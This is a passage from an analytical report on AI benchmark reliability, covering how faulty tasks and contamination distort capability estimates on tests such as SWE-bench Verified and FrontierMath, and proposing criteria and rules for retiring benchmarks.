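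The method needs benchmarks to have models in common, so Ho and colleagues dropped models with three or fewer benchmark scores. They also think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests, on which most models still score close to zero.

Turning the formula round gives the capability that a score $s$ implies:

$$C = D + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

The logarithm grows very quickly as $s$ approaches 100%. The table shows the gain in capability that one extra percentage point represents on a test with a slope of 2. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, and the last column uses that rate to convert each gain into time.

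| Rise in score | Rise in estimated capability | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 51% | 0.02 | 2 weeks |
| 80% to 81% | 0.03 | 3 weeks |
| 90% to 91% | 0.06 | 5 to 6 weeks |
| 97% to 98% | 0.21 | 4½ months |

The same faulty tasks therefore distort capability estimates much more at the top of the scale. Suppose 5% of a test's tasks are impossible. A model that solves half of the sound tasks scores 47.5% instead of 50%, and its estimated capability is 0.05 too low, or about a month of progress. A model that solves 99% of the sound tasks scores about 94% instead of 99%, and its estimate is 0.92 too low, or 20 months of progress.

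Correcting for faulty tasks can change a conclusion about progress, as the record on SWE-bench Verified shows. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* described progress as having slowed because the record rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. With a slope of 2, that is a gain of 0.18 units, less than the 0.28 expected in half a year. But if all 82 tasks that OpenAI found faulty were impossible, the record rose from 89.6% to 96.8% of the sound tasks. That is a gain of 0.62 units, more than twice the usual pace. Later models passed many of the 82, so the full correction is probably too large. Progress could have been slower or faster than usual, and the old scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

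These calculations use one test at a time, and the real index is less fragile because each model has taken several. In the method of Ho and colleagues, a score of 97% has only about 1% as much influence on a model's estimated capability as a score of 50% on the same test. But faulty tasks can also distort the test's curve. If they hold the best models at 84% while the formula assumes that scores can reach 100%, the fitted curve may overstate the test's difficulty or understate its slope. That changes the capability inferred from weaker models' scores.

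### How Epoch AI handles flawed tests in its index

When Epoch AI has an error rate for a benchmark, it corrects for the faulty questions by scaling up scores so that the highest possible honest score counts as 100%. For the first version of FrontierMath, it uses error rates of 43% in Tiers 1–3 and 40% in Tier 4, so a score of 30% on the old Tier 4 counts as 50%.

This correction works only if models fail the faulty questions. Applied to SWE-bench Verified with OpenAI's error rate, it would raise Claude Mythos Preview's score from 93.9% to 112%. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index limits scores to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so every model above the supposed ceiling would get the same score.

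SWE-bench Verified is still one of the 59 benchmarks in the index even though Epoch AI labels it "Flawed" elsewhere, so the label alone doesn't exclude a benchmark. Epoch AI doesn't state what error rate, if any, it applies to SWE-bench Verified. Keeping it is defensible, since many older models were tested on it and the index needs benchmarks that link older models to others.

Epoch AI's index lists the old and new versions of FrontierMath as separate tests. If a model has scores on both, the index uses only the newer one. This keeps nearly identical tests from counting twice, a weakness Ho and colleagues had pointed out in their method. It also means no model connects the two versions directly, so Epoch AI has to link them through other benchmarks, even though models with both scores would be the best evidence of how the versions compare.

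To avoid estimates based mostly on extreme scores, Epoch AI also requires a model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Once a model qualifies, its scores outside that range count too. The newer version of the calculation gives those scores more influence than before because it assumes less noise near 0% and 100%. By a rough estimate, a score of 97% now has more than 10% of the influence of a score of 50%, up from about 1%.

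Linking can't remove contamination, so if a developer's models have seen the answers to several tests, the index will overestimate their capability. Epoch AI acknowledges this and cites some evidence that developers of openly available models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively, which would make those models look closer to the leaders than they are.

The index can at least help find suspicious results. Ho and colleagues noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its other scores predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. They took this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on coding. Remembered fixes would also raise a model's score above the prediction, so an unexpectedly high score is a good reason to look at the model's patches.

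### Analyses that relied on faulty tests

Before the repair of FrontierMath, Epoch AI published *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. Models had between them solved 57% of the problems. Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems but assumed, to be careful, that 10% had errors. It concluded that another 20% were probably too hard for the models of the time, which left 70% within reach.

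The repair undermines this argument. If 42% of the problems were faulty and models had solved none of them, then models had already solved almost all of the 58% that were sound. Models probably did solve some of the faulty problems, since an error in the wording doesn't always change the expected answer. But many of the problems that seemed too hard for models may have been faulty. Epoch AI published the corrected benchmark and its changelog, so readers can redo the calculation. The article still gives the 10% estimate.

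The article also cites an Epoch AI projection of FrontierMath scores up to 2030. Checking such a forecast requires deciding which version of the benchmark counts. On the old version, a perfect model might score only about 60%, so a forecast of 80% could fail even if models solved every sound problem. On the new version, the forecast could come true early because the repair raised every model's score. The fairest approach is to report scores on both versions and say which one the forecaster had in mind. This is possible because Epoch AI has kept the old version available.

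In a more ambitious analysis that used both FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, Ho and colleagues found that the best models had improved 1.95 times as fast since April 2024 as before. That estimate could be too low because of strict grading or too high because of contamination. Their method also detected acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. They have published their code, so anyone can check whether the result holds without the suspect benchmarks.

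They considered the result more credible because METR's time horizons had started growing faster at about the same time. That comparison is weaker evidence for newer editions of the index, because Epoch AI has since added METR's time horizons to the benchmarks it combines. A mistake like the one METR corrected in March could now affect both measures.

### Archives, versions and warnings

How much anyone can rescue from an old test depends on what the evaluator kept.

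| What the evaluator kept | What others can still do |
|---|---|
| The total score | Adjust it for an average error rate |
| The result for each task | Leave out the faulty tasks and compare models on the rest |
| The model's answers or patches | Grade them again by a better standard |
| The harness and access to the model | Run the model again on a corrected test |

METR's study of patches that maintainers would reject depended on patches saved from Epoch AI's earlier runs. METR could have learned nothing about the quality of the code from the percentages alone.

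Epoch AI publishes records of its benchmark runs that show each exchange with the model and how the grader marked the answer. It blocks automated visitors to keep the records out of training data. It publishes only the records of the public problems for FrontierMath, and none for one older maths test because of a copyright question. Epoch AI could publish the remaining records once it retires FrontierMath.

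San Joaquin and colleagues want maintainers to plan an archive when they create the benchmark, and to include the data and the code that generated it. They also want each version to have a permanent identifier, as journal articles do, and the version number to appear wherever someone names the benchmark. If a developer gives only the date of a test, San Joaquin and colleagues would assume that the test used the version current at the time.

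Readers need the date of an old value as well as its version number, because values can change without a new version number. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists versions 1.0 and 1.1 and links to the data and code. METR introduced version 1.1 in January and corrected its calculation in March, so a value marked "1.1" may come from before or after the correction. The date also matters for the ECI, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when new results arrive, which can slightly change a model's value even if nobody has tested it again. Epoch AI has also replaced the original method of calculation, but it still uses part of that method for its separate scales in fields such as maths, as its *Domain-specific ECI* describes.

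A warning on old scores is most useful when it states whether they are likely to be too high or too low. Epoch AI's May notice on FrontierMath gave the kind of fault and its rough extent, so readers could infer that the scores were probably too low. A sentence or two added to the "Flawed" label on SWE-bench Verified could explain that strict tests may have lowered the scores and fixes the models had memorized may have raised them, so small differences between developers are unreliable.

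## When a benchmark should end

In February 2026, when the record on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, OpenAI considered the test finished. The original SWE-bench team thought it would not be saturated until scores reached somewhere between 87% and 95%, according to Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, which was published alongside an interview with two OpenAI researchers. The field had no accepted rule for deciding between the two views.

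### Seven criteria

In 2025, San Joaquin and colleagues proposed seven criteria for ending a benchmark. The last column of the table adds an assessment of how far measurement can determine whether each one is met.

| Criterion | What has gone wrong | Can anyone measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Scores are so near the ceiling that further gains reveal little | Mostly, but the cut-off is a choice |
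| Contamination | Models have memorised test data | Partly: probes can show that it exists, but rarely how many points it adds |
| Statistical bias | An uneven mix of answers lets a model score well without the ability | Yes |
| Annotation errors | Answers, labels or graders are wrong | Yes, once reviewers agree on what counts as an error |
| Obsolete task | The task is solved or no longer matters | No |
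| Invalidated assumptions | A simplification no longer fits the way people use models | No |
| Semantic drift | Words or labels have changed their meaning | Partly: new annotators can relabel a sample |

Statistical bias is the easiest flaw to check for. If 95% of the samples in an anomaly detection test are normal, a program that calls everything normal scores 95% without finding any anomalies. Benchmark builders only have to run such a program and see how it scores.

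San Joaquin and colleagues class annotation errors as a qualitative problem, but their example is a count. Researchers who checked the MMLU exam found errors in 6.49% of all the questions and in 57% of the virology questions they analysed. A single limit on the error rate for the whole exam would not reflect this difference. The errors matter little when comparing models' general knowledge, but anyone judging what a model knows about viruses can hardly rely on the virology score.

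Nobody can tell from a benchmark's scores that its tasks are obsolete or its assumptions outdated. Someone has to know what people want from models. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, gives unscrambling words the same weight as causal reasoning. In the "needle in a haystack" test, a model has to find one fact hidden in a long text, but people who use models to search documents usually need several facts and some reasoning about them.

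San Joaquin and colleagues deliberately set no thresholds. They compare their criteria to case law, in which precedents gradually show how to apply a general principle. That is reasonable for a field with few precedents, but until more exist, each side in a dispute can emphasize whichever criterion suits it. They also specify whether to repair or fully retire a benchmark for most of the criteria, but not for saturation.

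### Decisions by purpose

A decision to retire a benchmark has to specify which use of its scores should end. The table below does this for the four common uses and the three main failures. It is this report's synthesis of the evidence on SWE-bench and similar benchmarks, not a published framework. Each cell applies to a benchmark with only that failure.

| Use | Saturation | Gaming or contamination | Faulty items |
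|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking the leading models | End: the gaps are mostly noise | End: developers gained unequal and unknown amounts | Repair: correct or drop the tasks and rescore every model |
| Tracking progress | Restrict: keep the old results and measure new models on another test | End: gains may be memory, from an unknown date | Repair: rescore old and new models on the same version |
| Ruling out a danger | Restrict: a failure still reassures, but a pass is uninformative | Keep: leaked answers cause false alarms but don't hide an ability | Repair: strict graders can hide an ability |
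| Screening out weak models | Keep: weak models still score far lower | Keep: a model that fails despite leaked answers is a poor choice | Keep: a few bad tasks can't explain a large gap |

Keeping a contaminated test to rule out a danger makes sense only if the evaluators gave the model a good harness and got its best effort. Faulty graders are much more dangerous here. Until somebody repairs the graders, evaluators can multiply the score limit by the share of tasks they believe to be sound. At the error rate OpenAI found, this would lower Anthropic's limit for its 45 hard SWE-bench tasks from 22.5 to about 18.8. Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded that lower limit.

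SWE-bench Verified had both leaked answers and faulty tasks, so the stricter of the two decisions applies for each use. That means no longer using the benchmark to rank leading models or track progress, but keeping it for screening. Rewriting the over-strict tests would even make sense for ruling out a danger. Some models would still remember the solutions, so the rewritten tests would be useless for ranking, but a model that failed them would very probably lack the ability.

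A benchmark should end when its task is obsolete or its assumptions no longer hold, because fixing individual questions would not solve either problem. After that, it should be used only to study the past.

### Ending a test before its successor exists

None of these decisions depends on whether a better test is available. Many people would object that they should, because a poor measurement might be better than none.

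The main argument for ending a bad test immediately is that people act on its scores. When OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in July, it warned that flawed tests misrepresent the case for a model's safety and affect research priorities. In the Latent Space interview, Mia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president who helped create SWE-bench Verified, described one way this could happen. She thought that, with scores around 80%, the test had begun to measure how well a model guesses the name of a function. A team that keeps training its model to raise that score will make the model better at guessing names. OpenAI does not give an example of a project that a bad benchmark misdirected, so the size of this harm is unknown.

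A bad test can also reduce the demand for a good one. San Joaquin and colleagues argue that familiar benchmarks keep better alternatives from catching on. Conversely, Tom Adamczewski thought, speaking on Epoch AI's podcast, that if every benchmark were saturated, the one team with an unsaturated test would gain a huge reward. That reward matters more as tests get harder to build, and Epoch AI expects the new kinds of reasoning test to take more time and money than the old ones.

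The events of 2026 support this argument only in part. When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, other evaluators looked for a replacement, but many turned to SWE-bench Pro before anyone had audited it thoroughly. When OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, it had no other test to suggest. After a benchmark is retired, evaluators may adopt whichever test is available without checking whether it is valid.

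A flawed score usually still contains some information. Suppose one model is truly 2 points better than another, and the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.8 points. The better model then scores higher about 87% of the time. If the two have also memorised different numbers of answers, which typically shifts the difference by another 4 points in either direction, the better model still scores higher about 68% of the time.

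A reader who knows this can make some use of the ranking, but one who trusts it as much as before will expect to be wrong 13% of the time and will be wrong about 32% of the time. The ranking could even be worse than chance if the developers of weaker models are the ones who train on the answers. The harm comes largely from readers not knowing how much to discount the score, and hardly anyone can know because nobody has measured how much each model gained.

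The score is still mostly reliable for comparing models that are far apart. A participant in the Hacker News discussion of OpenAI's announcement said that a model at 40% is worse than one at 90%, but one at 93% may not be better at software engineering than one at 90%. Glaese accepted that the benchmark still measured an important ability, fixing a bug from a short report, but she no longer trusted further improvement above 80%.

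Stanford University's AIMS lab has data on how well SWE-bench Verified separates systems in general, covering 134 systems and all 500 tasks. The lab fitted a simple statistical model that gives each system one ability and each task one difficulty, then tested it on results it had held back. Given one success and one failure, the statistical model rated the success as more likely about 94% of the time. Part of this accuracy comes from differences in task difficulty, so the figure doesn't measure only how well the test separates systems, but it does suggest that the results are orderly over a wide range of ability.

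SWE-bench co-creator Ofir Press made a similar case in his reply to OpenAI in the Hacker News thread *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. He defended the test for models scoring below 93.9% and named two tests from his team that were not yet saturated. According to SWE-bench's website, one has 300 tasks in nine programming languages, and the other has 480 tasks whose reports include images. The maintainers have kept the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard running alongside them. The two sets could replace the old test for some uses, but anyone ranking leading models with them should first check them for the faults OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

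Press did not address leaked answers in his reply, but in a later post he rejected the claim that SWE-bench and ProgramBench are invalid because their data are public (Press, 2026). He pointed out that models score close to 0% when such a test first appears, so they can't have memorised the answers. Claude 2's score of 1.96% in 2023 fits this. The argument works for models of that time, but it does not cover models trained after people had spent years discussing the tasks online. OpenAI reported evidence that models trained on a problem were more likely to solve it, because they had learned details that the description left out.

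The best reason to keep a flawed test may be that the alternatives are harder to check. In the same Hacker News discussion, one user wanted companies to stop quoting benchmarks and let the community judge each model. Others asked which community he meant. One had seen some users praise GPT-5.5 extravagantly and others call it stupider than GPT-5.4, and another suspected that companies paid for some of the praise. Outsiders can find the mistakes in a public test, as they did with SWE-bench Pro, but they can't audit users' impressions. Developers' private judgements, such as Anthropic's staff survey on Opus 4.6, are even harder to check. METR's study did a lot to discredit the automatic grades, but METR still does not tell people to stop comparing models with benchmarks. It wants forecasters to treat benchmarks as one piece of evidence among several.

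If everyone stops running the old test at once, too few models may have scores on both it and its eventual successor to link the two tests. A few evaluators could keep running the old test to provide that overlap, without publishing the scores as news.

Most of these arguments support using a bad test only for limited purposes. Those limits are hard to enforce. OpenAI criticized only the use of the scores in launches of leading models, but Anthropic kept quoting them for such models. A developer can copy a score into a launch announcement and leave out the warning that came with it.

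Maintainers could make it harder to advertise tiny gains by reporting scores only in bands ten points wide. Latent Space's host joked that the AI companies take turns raising the record on SWE-bench Verified by 0.1 points, which is half a task on a 500-task test. Bands would still separate a model at 45% from one at 85%, but Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, at 87.6% and 88.6%, would be in the same band, and developers would have no 0.1-point record to announce. Developers could still run the test and publish exact scores, and they would dispute results near the edge of a band, but readers would have an official result to compare with the advertised one.

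A contaminated test should stop being used to rank leading models at once, even if it has no successor. Readers can't correct the scores, and the decisions that depend on them can usually wait or rest on a trial of the models themselves. Safety decisions are different because a developer might be glad to lose a test for a dangerous capability that its model is about to pass. If policies treat the danger as absent whenever no test can detect it, ending the test makes release easier. They should instead treat the danger as unresolved and keep the precautions in place until other evidence rules it out. The developer then gains nothing from losing the test and has a good reason to pay for a new one.

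### Retirement rules fixed at launch

San Joaquin and colleagues advise builders to have a retirement plan when they create a benchmark, though at minimum they ask only for a plan to archive it. They also cite a 2025 paper, co-written by one of them, which argues that an evaluation should state the conditions under which it stops being valid. Deciding this early is attractive because nobody yet knows whose model will be ahead when the rule applies.

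Such a rule would also protect people who retire a test for good reasons. Latent Space noted that OpenAI was moving to a benchmark on which its models trailed, even behind Google's Gemini 3, which a purely selfish company would be unlikely to do. Two months later, one user in the Hacker News discussion still complained about moving goalposts, and another wondered whether the announcement was a response to DeepSeek V4, a rival model that users were discussing as new. With a published rule, OpenAI could have pointed to the condition that the benchmark had met.

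The simplest rule is to retire a test from ranking once a model reaches a certain score. Builders need to know the error ceiling to choose that score, but they usually don't know it at launch. In 2024, OpenAI had just removed the tasks its reviewers considered faulty, so a limit in the high nineties would have looked sensible. Its 2026 audit implied a ceiling of 83.6%. In the Latent Space interview, OpenAI researcher Olivia Watkins would not name a figure but thought it quite possible that models had already reached the highest score achievable without cheating.

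In this case, the choice of limit made less difference than one might expect from the argument about it. By April, Claude Opus 4.7 had reached the lower end of the SWE-bench creators' range of 87% to 95%, and Claude Mythos Preview was near the upper end. Their rule would have retired the test only about two months after OpenAI did. But applying it would not have revealed that the tasks were faulty or the answers memorised.

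A model can also reach a score limit by luck. Suppose a rule retires a benchmark as soon as any model scores 85%. Ten models have a true level of 82%, and each score has an independent standard error of 1.5 points. The chance that at least one of them reaches 85% is about 21%. Requiring the same model to reach the limit again in a second run lowers that chance to about 0.5%, which justifies the small extra effort.

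A better harness, such as the one Epoch AI adopted for SWE-bench Verified in February, can also push a score past the limit without any luck, so a rule should specify the harness and its version. A developer that wanted to keep the test in use could instead publish scores only from a weak harness.

Builders could instead base the rule on how closely the top scores cluster. The saturation index is designed to give everyone the same result from the same leaderboard, which would prevent many arguments. But Akhtar and colleagues do not intend its bins as strict limits, and an example shows why. In the invented test with 500 tasks, the five best models score between 77% and 81%, and the index is 0.90. A new model then scores 94%, which makes the fifth-best score 78%. The index falls to 0.08, and the test no longer appears saturated. If the new model had memorised the answers, the rule would have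 kept the benchmark in use when it was least trustworthy.

The developer of that model could also push the index back up by submitting five nearly identical versions that score between 93.5% and 94.5%. These would fill all five top places and raise the index to 0.98, even though neither the tasks nor the rivals' models had changed. Counting only one model per developer would stop this, but a developer could still influence the result by withholding a score.

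A rule that ends a benchmark when too many of its tasks are broken can give different results depending on who counts them. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, engineers found 34.1% of tasks broken and agents found 27.4%, although both reviewed the same flagged tasks. If Scale AI had promised to end the benchmark at 30%, it would have had to do so under the engineers' count but not the agents'. Such a rule needs to define a broken task, name an independent reviewer and specify what happens when reviewers disagree.

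It would be safer to use a score limit to start an audit than to end the test automatically. If a share $e$ of the tasks is faulty and a model with score $s$ fails all of them, the faulty share of its failures is

$$\frac{e}{1-s}$$

If 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks are faulty, as OpenAI's figure suggests, they would make up a third of a model's failures by the time it scored 50%. A reviewer who read 30 random failures would come across about ten of them. At 70%, more than half of the failures would be faulty tasks. So maintainers could promise small audits at 50% and 70% and repair the test well before the leading models' scores bunched together. The first audit would probably miss some faults because, as Watkins said, a bad test is much easier to spot next to a strong model's best attempt. Since these audits cover only failures, reviewers would also have to read a sample of passes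 to catch lenient graders.

Some tests have no maximum score on which to base a retirement rule. Participants in the Hacker News discussion compared SWE-bench with the SPEC benchmarks for computer hardware, which never saturate because a faster processor is always conceivable. They were still gamed. One participant recalled that some compilers, the programs that translate code for a processor, contained optimisations made for particular SPEC tests and useful for almost nothing else. Epoch AI recommends several AI tests without a fixed maximum, including one that measures how well a model can train other models. Retirement rules for these tests would have to rely on checks for gaming, such as comparing a model's results on published and new problems.

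An expiry date is the hardest rule to manipulate. A benchmark might stop being used to rank models after a year unless an independent reviewer renews it with evidence that its tasks are sound and its scores still distinguish the models. The people who want to keep the test would then have to justify it, and a benchmark whose builders have run out of money would lapse without anyone having to track them down. GPQA, a science test that lasted about two years, would have needed a renewal. A year would have been too long for SWE-bench Pro, whose faults an outsider had described five months after launch, so the rule would also need to let anyone with evidence of serious faults request an early review.
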